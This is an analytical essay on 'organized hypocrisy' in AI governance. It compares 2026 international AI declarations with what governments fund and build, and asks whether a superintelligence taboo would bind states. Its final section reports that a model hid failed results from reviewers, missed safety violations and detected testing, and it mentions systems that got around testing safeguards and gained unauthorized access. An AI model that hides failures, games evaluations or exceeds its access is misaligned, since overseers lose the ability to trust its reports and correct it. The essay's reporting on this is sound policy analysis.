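# Organized hypocrisy in AI governance: states that endorse restraint while pursuing advanced AI

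## What organized hypocrisy is, and what a taboo on superintelligence would be

On 21 September 2026, twenty-two political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, in which they declared that artificial intelligence must remain under human control. One of them, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union. Earlier that year, the Commission had opened a Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to speed the development of large European AI models.

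Organized hypocrisy is a lasting inconsistency between the norms an organization or state professes and what it does, which persists because different audiences or pressures demand different things. The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson developed the idea in studies of town government, and the American political scientist Stephen Krasner then applied it to international relations. For AI, the question is whether publicly endorsing a taboo on building superintelligence would restrain governments over time or mainly make it easier for them to keep pursuing it.

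This literature uses "organized hypocrisy" as an analytic term, not an insult. Christensen and colleagues point out in *Timely hypocrisy* that a hypocrite, in the older sense of the word, condemned others for doing what he did himself. People now apply the word to almost any mismatch between words and deeds, even when nobody has preached. Brunsson doubts that the mismatch is always a fault. *Organizational Hypocrisy* (2006), a Government Executive magazine article on the US government's response to Hurricane Katrina, reports his view that hypocrisy may be the only way some organizations can operate.

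### Brunsson: talk, decisions and action

Brunsson (1989), in *The Organization of Hypocrisy*, argued that an organization's ideology and actions can conflict systematically, and that this conflict can help it survive. An earlier article, *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986), had already described the mechanism. Organizations depend on other people's money, goods and labor, and they win this support partly by showing that they share their supporters' values. This is harder when the supporters disagree, as when a company has to make high profits while also providing many jobs and little pollution. A company can sometimes avoid the conflict by moving to a part of the market where everyone wants the same thing, but a government cannot.

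An organization has three kinds of output: talk, decisions and products, meaning whatever it makes or does. Talk and decisions can be inconsistent more easily than products can, since a building, for example, either stands or doesn't. So an organization can talk in line with one group's norms, decide in line with another's and act in line with a third's.

Brunsson's best example comes from a Swedish local government that he calls Runtown. Voters wanted a lot of construction, but the town could afford only one large project. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments, put a school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians drew up a new list with the school next to last. A month later, they passed a budget that left the school out and included four other projects from the list. Over the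 following year, the town carried out only one of these, a new town hall. In under twelve months, and with hardly any money, the politicians had supported many projects, most of them only in lists, promises or budgets.

Inconsistency arises easily when different departments answer to different people, even if nobody is two-faced. Brunsson calls it decoupling when an organization keeps its formal policy and actual practice apart so that each can satisfy a different demand. Organizations decouple over time (conflict before an election, action afterwards), between issues, between outside audiences and between their own subunits. Some Runtown politicians voted for a measure in the town's executive, where they thought their job was to get things done, and against the same measure in the council, where they thought their job was to display disagreement. The equivalent in AI policy would be a foreign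 ministry that signs declarations while an industry ministry buys computing power, with each doing its job properly.

He also makes a stronger suggestion, hedged with a "maybe", that talk in one direction can make action in the other direction easier. His example is the liberal government that took office in Sweden in the late 1970s after 44 years of socialist rule and then carried out the most extensive socialization of industry the country had seen. A publisher's summary of the third edition of *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (Brunsson, 2019) describes organizations that compensate for their actions with contradictory decisions, and vice versa. If that is right, a declaration of restraint could help a program to build advanced AI survive. The evidence in 1986, though, was limited to studies of Swedish municipalities and a few remarks about national politics. An ordinary broken election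 promise would also have looked much like the Runtown school case for the first few weeks.

### Krasner: why a norm can last while rulers break it

Krasner (1999), in *Sovereignty*, borrowed the term to describe how states treat the principle that outsiders have no authority inside another state's borders. He concluded that states have never respected it reliably. The principle is usually called Westphalian sovereignty, but Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, traces it to jurists of the later eighteenth century, not to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648.

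Krasner's explanation rests on two ways of choosing, which he takes from the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen. Under a logic of consequences, an actor picks the action it expects to serve its aims best. Under a logic of appropriateness, it does what it thinks someone in its position ought to do in that situation. Krasner claims that the logic of consequences usually prevails in international politics. Rulers want to stay in power and answer mainly to people at home, who may or may not care about an international principle. No authority above the states can stop them. The principles also conflict, so a ruler who endorses both universal human rights and non-intervention will sooner or later have to breach one of them.

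Greece is one of his cases. When it was recognized as an independent state in 1832, Britain, France and Russia lent it 60 million francs on condition that treasury receipts went first to servicing the debt. By 1838 a French administrator ran all of its finances. Greece defaulted, and when it began to borrow heavily again after 1878, it had to pledge revenues including the customs of Athens and Piraeus and the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. In 1897 it lost a war with Turkey and could pay neither its creditors nor the indemnity. To get new loans, it had to accept a Control Commission with absolute control over the revenues that would fund the payments. Each major power appointed one member. A member of the Greek parliament said that this suspended the country's independence.

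Under a logic of appropriateness, the great powers should never have asked and the Greek government should have refused, but both sides had good reasons to go ahead under a logic of consequences. Greece remained legally sovereign throughout, and the principle of non-intervention outlasted the Commission. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, describes the resulting picture of sovereignty as a durable script backed by weak institutions. Rulers know the script and return to it, but little stops them from departing from it.

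A second case is closer to AI declarations because it involves signing agreements. By September 1987 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania had each ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments then in existence. The United States had ratified six and Switzerland eight, while Sweden and Norway had ratified 18 each. Clearly, nobody could have judged from these counts how a country treated its citizens. Krasner suggests that governments may sign without meaning it out of cynicism, to impress third parties, or because they believe signing such things is what a modern state does. He thinks signing may have no consequences for a repressive government if monitoring is weak and few people at home support the norm.

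### What the reviewers objected to

The main objection to Krasner is that he counted violations of sovereignty but not the cases in which it was respected. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, admired the catalog of violations but argued that respected sovereignty may far outweigh violated sovereignty if we count every policy area that outsiders left alone, in every state and every year since 1648. Krasner had replied in advance that he had looked in all the likely places and found violations in each, but this doesn't show how common violations were elsewhere. Philpott also argued that because Krasner studied breaches, he had little evidence on why rulers complied when they did, and so could not show that norms played no part.

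That criticism seems right, and it applies directly to AI. Anyone who counts only the times a government broke a pledge will conclude that the pledge was worthless. The record also has to include the systems the government chose not to build and the money it chose not to spend, which are far harder to find.

Philpott's other complaint concerns constitutive rules, the rules that define who the players are. Krasner denied that world politics has any. He argued that a chess game is over if a player moves a bishop in a straight line, whereas states violate sovereignty constantly and carry on. Philpott answered that a better comparison is rough street basketball, where players foul all the time, but a foul makes sense only because everybody knows the rules. On this view, sovereignty keeps coming back because it is what makes something a state. Philpott says that by leaving this out, Krasner can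 explain the hypocrisy but not why it is organized. If he is correct, sovereignty is a poor guide to how long other norms survive repeated violation. A taboo on superintelligence would not define what a state is, so it could fade.

Kingsbury (2000), reviewing *Sovereignty*, raised a counterexample in a footnote. Some rulers thought the European Convention on Human Rights might have real consequences, and the later influence of its institutions suggests that they were correct. Kingsbury asked why the same could not be true of sovereignty. Krasner's own 2001 article reports that decisions under the Convention changed detention practices in Belgium and Germany and trial procedures in Sweden. He attributes this influence to signatories who believed in the rules and built a court to apply them. Kingsbury also noticed that Brunsson did not treat action as more real than talk, whereas in Krasner's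 account action is what counts and talk tends to look like decoration. This difference matters for AI because the question is partly whether states' talk of restraint has any effect.

In *The durability of organized hypocrisy*, Krasner (2010) later argued that the gap persists because the actors who matter have no incentive to close it. He thought that could change if the most powerful states faced threats to their core security that existing rules could not accommodate. The gap would then widen or states would rewrite the rules, and he did not prefer either outcome to the hypocrisy.

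### A four-part test

A workable test for organized hypocrisy, drawn from both accounts, has four parts:

1. A government has publicly endorsed a norm.
2. The norm is definite enough that an outsider could recognize a breach.
3. The government acts against the norm while its endorsement still stands.
4. The gap persists because words and conduct serve different audiences.

Suppose a country called Marland signs a text that bars states from training very large AI models until foreign inspectors have approved the plan. Its national laboratory then trains two such models without involving inspectors. Marland's diplomats keep praising the text at conferences to please allies, while its industry minister praises the laboratory at home because voters want jobs. Newspapers report both, and ten years later nothing has changed. This case meets all four criteria for organized hypocrisy, but with small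 changes it would no longer qualify.

Suppose Marland's minister announces that the country owns ten thousand advanced chips when it owns fifty thousand. This is a lie about a fact, and the remedy is to count the chips. Marland may never have endorsed any norm about them.

Or suppose the laboratory is inside a mountain and the government would deny everything if anyone found it. That would be covert cheating, which works only while the audience doesn't know about it, whereas organized hypocrisy can continue in full view, as it did in Runtown. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the cheating would become organized hypocrisy if a journalist exposed the laboratory and Marland then kept both the laboratory and its signature for another decade.

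A Marland that declines to sign, and says why, is not hypocritical in any sense. For example, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI during the same week in September 2026 that the 22 leaders published their call, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*. Critics can call that reckless, but not a broken promise.

A change of policy fails the third part of the test. If a new government in Marland publicly withdraws its signature before it starts training, it no longer endorses restraint when the breach occurs. A government that starts training and withdraws two years later has practiced organized hypocrisy for those two years.

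Conditional pledges cause more confusion. If Marland says "we stop if they stop" and its rival carries on, Marland can carry on too without breaking its word. Krasner distinguishes contracts, in which each side's conduct depends on the other's, from conventions, in which each side undertakes to behave in a certain way whatever the others do. He devised these terms for agreements that limit a state's own sovereignty, but they are useful here too. A state breaks a contract-like pledge only if it carries on after its rival has stopped. Before calling a government hypocritical, a critic therefore has to check what it promised and whether its claims about the rival were honest.

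The last case is plain failure. Marland promises to have an inspectorate running by 2028 and funds it, but cannot hire anyone who understands the machines and misses the date. Nobody benefits from the gap, and officials are visibly trying to close it. This distinction is the hardest to draw in practice because, Brunsson suspects, much of what researchers call failed implementation was never meant to succeed. He writes that politicians can be expected to make a decision and leave others to carry it out precisely when they do not want the action. An observer can look for signs of effort, such as money actually spent or officials who lost their jobs over the delay, but sometimes will not be able to tell.

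By this test, von der Leyen's Commission is not engaged in organized hypocrisy. The text she signed asks for human control, mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It does not ask anyone to stop building large models, so a competition to build them does not breach it. France and Germany planned to join the Commission in a further project, which CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes as the best funded non-profit AI effort in the world. That project would not breach the text either. European governments would breach it if, for example, they paid for a model and released it without the tests they had called for. Many accusations of hypocrisy about AI probably fail in this way, because the critic has in mind a stricter norm than the one the government endorsed.

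### What the taboo would forbid

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave. One government's promise becomes a norm only when other governments expect the same conduct of it and of themselves. A restraint norm is the expectation that states should not build, deploy or use some kind of AI, or should do so only under stated conditions.

A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat the act as unthinkable rather than weighing it case by case. In March and Olsen's terms, people follow the logic of appropriateness and never begin to calculate consequences. The usual comparison is the nuclear taboo, the widespread refusal to regard nuclear weapons as just another weapon. Leaders cannot create a taboo by signing a document. They can say they have ruled out an act, but only their later conduct, and that of their successors, can show whether they have stopped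 considering it.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot run a negotiation or plan a factory is too narrow to qualify. Uncontrollable superintelligence is superintelligence that its operators cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down.

Governments have mostly endorsed something looser. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister asked nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Campaigners have written something closer to a prohibition. The declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely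 and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Strictly speaking, this is a moratorium, because it names the conditions under which building could begin. A taboo on *uncontrollable* superintelligence needs no such conditions, because it would never have covered a system that people could show to be controllable.

That formula requires somebody to judge whether a planned system would be controllable, and if each government judges its own, none will ever find that it is building a forbidden one. The norm would then fail the second part of the test, and no one could catch a government breaking it. The campaigners' version does better because it relies on a scientific consensus, which the builder doesn't control. Their declaration also rules out designs that let a system replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. An inspector could at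 least look for those features in a system's plans, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a system is "superintelligent".

The taboo would have to forbid building superintelligence, not only releasing it. A rule requiring tests before deployment, like the one the 22 leaders asked for, lets a developer finish the system first, which may be too late if no one can control it. The taboo would also have to cover deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. Otherwise, a government could spend twenty years trying and not violate the taboo until it succeeded.

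A government can build superintelligence in its own laboratory, pay someone else to build it, or allow a company on its territory to do so. The last route is the most open to dispute. A government whose private firms race toward superintelligence would still comply with a text that says only "states shall not build". An effective taboo would have to stop governments from permitting superintelligence as well as from building or funding it. It would still allow most AI work, including ordinary commercial models, medical systems and research into how to control more capable machines.

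### Binding or cover

Suppose that many governments endorse such a taboo and that some do not mean it. There are two main accounts of what happens next.

According to the binding hypothesis, endorsing a norm constrains a state's conduct over time, even if the endorsement was insincere. The usual mechanism is rhetorical entrapment, in which a state that has professed a norm finds it harder to act or argue against it later. Laboratories might change little soon after the signing, but friction should appear over the following years. Officials would cite the pledge when arguing against a project, and sometimes win. Ministers who wanted to go ahead would feel obliged to explain why the pledge didn't cover their system. Programs would shrink or be hidden because getting caught would have more serious consequences. Later agreements would have tighter wording and some means of checking compliance.

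According to the cover hypothesis, endorsing restraint relieves pressure on a state and so helps it continue the contrary conduct. If this is right, critics would ease off after the state signs a declaration. There would be fewer protests and parliamentary questions, and ministers would answer the remaining questions by pointing to the signature. Budgets for the most capable systems would hold steady or grow, and the state would build those systems openly because it faced no penalty for doing so. New declarations would continue to appear but would be no more definite than the old ones.

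A gap between a government's words and its conduct in the first year or two fits both hypotheses equally well, so it can't show which one is right. Secrecy is also ambiguous. It may mean that the norm has made exposure damaging, but governments hide advanced technology from rivals anyway. Both accounts could also be true, since a declaration could quiet critics for five years and then be quoted by the next generation of critics.

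Another possibility, which Krasner's figures on human rights treaties bring to mind, is that the endorsement has no effect. The government would have built the same systems, at the same speed and with the same amount of criticism, if it had never signed. From outside, this is easy to mistake for cover because the building continues in both cases. But the signature makes the building easier only under the cover hypothesis, and showing that would require evidence that opposition fell because of the signature.

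Compliance can also appear to support the binding hypothesis when the norm had no effect. Governments that never wanted superintelligence will readily sign and then not build it, but they wouldn't have built it anyway. Better evidence would come from governments that wanted to build it and had the means, but stopped after endorsing the norm, even though stopping put them at some disadvantage.

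## What governments have promised about AI

Judging whether a pledge restrains a government requires knowing exactly what the government pledged, which often depends on the verb. A government that commits to publish its test results can fail to do so, whereas one that merely recognizes the importance of publishing them has kept its word by signing. The diplomats who draft statements on AI know this difference, and they have often used "recognize" and "explore".

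### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first major international text came from a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to meet again, but none of them promised to refrain from anything.

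In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds before the next summit for when AI risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies made a separate, stricter pledge. Each would set its own threshold for intolerable risk and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. This is the plainest promise in the summit series not to build something, but it came from companies, not governments.

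The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. About sixty governments and international bodies, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement gave too little practical detail on global governance and too little attention to national security. If the British explanation was sincere, a government can refuse to sign without wanting less restraint.

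Both countries came back for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. More than eighty governments and organizations, again including China, endorsed its declaration, far more than had endorsed the Bletchley text. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary initiatives, and it was no more demanding than the Bletchley text.

### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, told a news agency that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported the remark on 16 September. A week earlier, a team leader at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly about the speed of development. Five days after the article appeared, Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call for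 Control of Frontier AI Models.

The launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the European Commission's president. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the original signatories. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, were not, and neither were Britain, France, Japan or India.

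The strongest sentence in the text that the President of Finland published is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but it doesn't specify who is responsible for ensuring this. The signers then make three requests, each to a different group.

The signers ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access to judge the risks. This is slightly odd, because a company cannot make anything mandatory for its competitors. Governments can, and 20 of them were represented among the signers, but no signer promises to pass a law.

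Governments and regional organizations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The signers' most ambitious request is for United Nations member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. A taboo on superintelligence would need verification, so it matters that the signers raised it. But states would meet only once a system had crossed a threshold, and nobody would have to stop before reaching one.

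### Xi, Trump and the "super intelligence" dialogue

Three days after the launch, Xi Jinping stood in the White House and said "we" had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times, in *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), read this as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails. That seems right given everything else he had said, though taken literally his words could describe a freeze.

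Xi's sentence is close to the central sentence of the Call, which China had not signed. States can apparently profess the principle of human control while giving up very little. Xi did not name any type of system that China would forgo or any way for outsiders to check compliance. He also had a reason to sound responsible next to Trump, since China was objecting to American export controls on semiconductors at the time.

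The summit produced an agreement, which the two governments described differently. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, says the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue" and does not mention super intelligence. Both versions include a communication channel for incidents and say the next exchange will take place by the end of November 2026.

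Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would have to tell the other. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought that its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. That is a fair defense of the dialogue as crisis management, but a hotline can work without limiting what either side builds.

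The name could mislead people, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. The two governments have therefore not agreed to talk about superintelligence in particular. If the American usage spreads, a taboo on superintelligence becomes harder to state, because a ban on "super intelligence" would sound like a ban on software that millions of people already use.

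The AI item can be compared with one four places earlier in Xinhua's list, in which the two leaders agree that Iran should honor its commitment to "not developing nuclear weapons". That clause names a country, an act and an object, so the same governments, at the same summit, could evidently write about a prohibition on development when they wanted one.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden made a fairly definite statement about AI, affirming the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An observer could at least say what would breach it, namely letting a machine make a launch decision. But the statement covers only one use of AI, and a state could build superintelligence without ever connecting it to a missile.

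### American refusals and an American accord

The Trump administration has been unusually open about its opposition to international AI governance. Trump rejected it at the United Nations in the same week as the Call. After the Xi summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and that the United States had asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI.

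On 29 September, however, Trump signed voluntary safety standards with the leaders of the largest American AI companies as calls for tighter guardrails mounted, CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The accord provides for four layers of controls on the most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and it leaves room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and used the occasion to support building data centers faster.

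Trump said of the AI deal, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," and added that he had signed it as president, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature makes the deal a government endorsement, so the United States should not be classed simply as a country that refuses restraint. Trump has refused to let other countries constrain American AI while endorsing a domestic norm that companies should have their systems audited.

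Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, objected that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This is a more serious weakness than the lack of legal force. A promise with no legal force can still embarrass people who break it, as long as everyone knows what they promised. But if a company decides for itself what an adequate audit is, critics have little basis for saying it broke its promise.

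### The Paris Call

The most detailed text of the autumn came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Governments and companies signed it together, so it is hard to tell who promised what.

Sources differ on which governments signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian page described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the lists were probably compiled at different times. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Only five of the 20 countries on the September launch list appear on the Dutch list in November.

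*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Macron nevertheless announced, after a meeting of about fifty participants, that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone).

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the signers want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version of the sentence omits "verification", possibly because of a late edit, since the Canadian page went up about an hour before the French one. The French and Dutch versions use the word only in a summary of what the participants agreed was urgent, and no later clause sets up a body to verify anything.

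Some of the later clauses contain substantive commitments. The signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Policymakers commit to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without retaliation. Developers commit to install fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That commitment goes further than the Call for Control, which asks only for tests before deployment. The signers also name loss of control as a risk that their common evaluation framework should address.

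Other clauses are weaker than they first appear. The signers promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but this covers standards that national authorities have established or recognized, so it requires nothing where a country has none. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text adds "as appropriate" a few words later. On serious incidents, the signers see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

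Safety groups split over the result. The civil society signers on the Canadian list include SaferAI and LawZero, the organization of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The French group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc's report noted that it set no shared risk limits. Ministers in Seoul had agreed two and a half years earlier to work out roughly such limits.

Three days after the Paris meeting, ministers from Britain and Norway, which had both signed the Paris Call, agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026). They commit to explore cooperation on AI testing and security, computing infrastructure, and the joint development of military AI. They add that the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The statement does not contradict the Paris Call, whose signatories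 had not agreed to forgo military AI.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would try to negotiate when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept from bad actors.

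The first of these is the most relevant to superintelligence, because a system that nobody could stop would fail it. The fourth is more a hope than a rule. Burnham called this drawing "a line in the sand", but there is no text to sign yet. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States, which is a member, wants to keep AI governance out of it. Unless the US government changes its position, Britain will have to weaken the compact or take it to another forum.

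### The texts side by side

| Text | Who has to act | Main verb | Object | Conditions | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Resolve to cooperate | Understanding of AI risks | None | Further summit in 2024 | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work out | Shared risk thresholds | None | Next summit | None |
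| Seoul company pledge, 2024 | 16 companies | Commit not to develop or deploy | Models with intolerable risks | Applies if safeguards fail; company sets the threshold | Frameworks due by the next summit | Published frameworks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments and bodies | Affirm | Inclusive, sustainable AI | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 governments and bodies | Endorse | Wider access to AI's benefits | Voluntary | None | None |
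| Call for Control, September 2026 | Companies, governments and UN members | Call for; explore | Testing, incident reports, a possible institution | None | None | Independent evaluators; verification if the institution comes about |
| Xi's statement, September 2026 | "We", presumably China and the US | Ensure | Human control of AI development | None | None | None |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | Exchange views; establish | Risks and benefits; incident channel | "Incident" undefined | November 2026 for the next exchange | None |
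| Trump accord, September 2026 | AI companies | Adopt voluntarily | Controls, monitoring, audits | Companies define the scope | None reported | Independent audits; board oversight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments, researchers and companies | Commit; recognize | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels | "Where appropriate"; national standards | None | Third-party evaluation; published findings |
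| UK-Norway statement, November 2026 | Both governments | Explore | Computing, defense, AI security | Existing laws, policies and resources | None | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Future signers | Still to negotiate | Human control, disclosure, outside checks, beneficial use | Not settled | Britain's 2027 G20 presidency | Independent experts |

### What would break each promise

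For several of the commitments listed, it's hard to think of any act that would count as a breach. A government could hardly violate the 2025 Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration without openly opposing inclusive AI. The agreement between Britain and Norway isn't legally binding, and they promised only to explore possibilities. The firmest promise in the Bletchley Declaration was to meet again, which its signers did in Seoul.

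The Call for Control is harder to classify because its signers mostly ask others to act. A company that skips independent evaluation ignores the Call but does not break a promise, since no company signed. A signing government would contradict itself if it released its own model untested or refused to share reports of serious incidents. It would also be in an awkward position if it blocked United Nations discussion of the proposed institution. But it could discuss the institution for years, decide against it and still have explored it.

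The clearest test of the US-China agreement is the date. Failing to hold the November exchange would have broken the agreement, as would never opening the channel. But a side that kept quiet about an accident could claim it was not an "incident". A company would breach the Trump accord if it refused all audits, but an undemanding audit might meet its terms. China would violate Xi's statement by knowingly allowing developers to run a system that no human could control.

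The Paris Call is the easiest of these promises to break. Journalists could fairly say that a signing government had broken it if that government dismissed an official for reporting a dangerous model through the proper channel, or withheld harmless test results. They could say the same of a signing company that trained a model with no means of shutting it down. The Seoul ministers' promise is the one that governments most plainly failed to keep, since their deadline passed without shared thresholds.

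The wording became somewhat tighter between Bletchley and the Paris Call, as the binding hypothesis predicts. Signers went from resolving to cooperate to committing to specific measures, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, and the Paris text cites the Seoul company pledge and the Call for Control as groundwork. But AI also changed in those three years. The leaders who signed the Call mention systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and governments might have written stronger texts in response even without the Bletchley meeting. The tighter commitments also cover only evaluation, reporting and shutdown, not the decision to build the systems.

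### Whether anyone has ruled out building superintelligence

None of these texts forbids a state to build superintelligence or requires it to stop a company from doing so. A government could fund an attempt and still fully honor the Paris Call if it tested the system, published what it could and kept a working off switch. The texts cover control, testing and reporting, but in many of them governments only ask for these things or agree to consider them.

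The texts already ban uncontrollable superintelligence by implication, because if AI must always remain under human control, nobody may build a system that humans cannot control. A leader who signed the Call and then knowingly approved such a system would have broken his word. But each government would still be judging its own systems, so a breach would probably come to light only after the system was running.

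Some former leaders have supported an explicit ban. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with the same two conditions as the campaigners' declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*. No serving government endorses such a ban in the official texts from Bletchley to Manchester. One could conceivably have done so elsewhere, but campaigners would have every reason to publicize it.

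Burnham came closest to naming an act that a government might forbid when he called AI self-improvement without human direction a dangerous tipping point. His four guardrails would require developers to be open about such a system and able to intervene in it, but would not forbid them to build it.

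## What the same governments have built, funded and permitted

Most of the official texts leave governments free to build data centers, buy chips and pay for large AI models, so a government's AI budget doesn't show that it broke its word. A critic needs evidence of an uncontrolled system, or of a narrower failure such as a skipped test or a concealed incident, in a country that had promised not to allow it.

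This defense works only if building capacity is separate from building systems that nobody can control. The British government has published some of the best official evidence that the two may not stay separate for long.

### Britain

The day before Burnham called for a line in the sand, the two directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's research body on AI risk, sent him a four-page letter. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend, and that they had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

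*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter, which expresses concern partly because companies already use AI to develop AI. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity. AISI had also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time was under five months by February and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

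OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In AISI's evaluation, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 percent when it also saw the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. In 85 percent of runs it suspected it was being examined, so its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

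Whether governments already permit uncontrollable AI depends on what "control" means. If it means a guarantee that a model will do as its developers intend, every country with a frontier developer permits systems that lack it. Current models are mostly controllable in the sense that people can notice a problem and switch them off. Burnham's first guardrail requires both kinds of control, and on a strict reading, the models on sale in Britain on the day he spoke did not meet the first requirement.

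The directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". This forecast doesn't establish that anyone has permanently lost control of a model.

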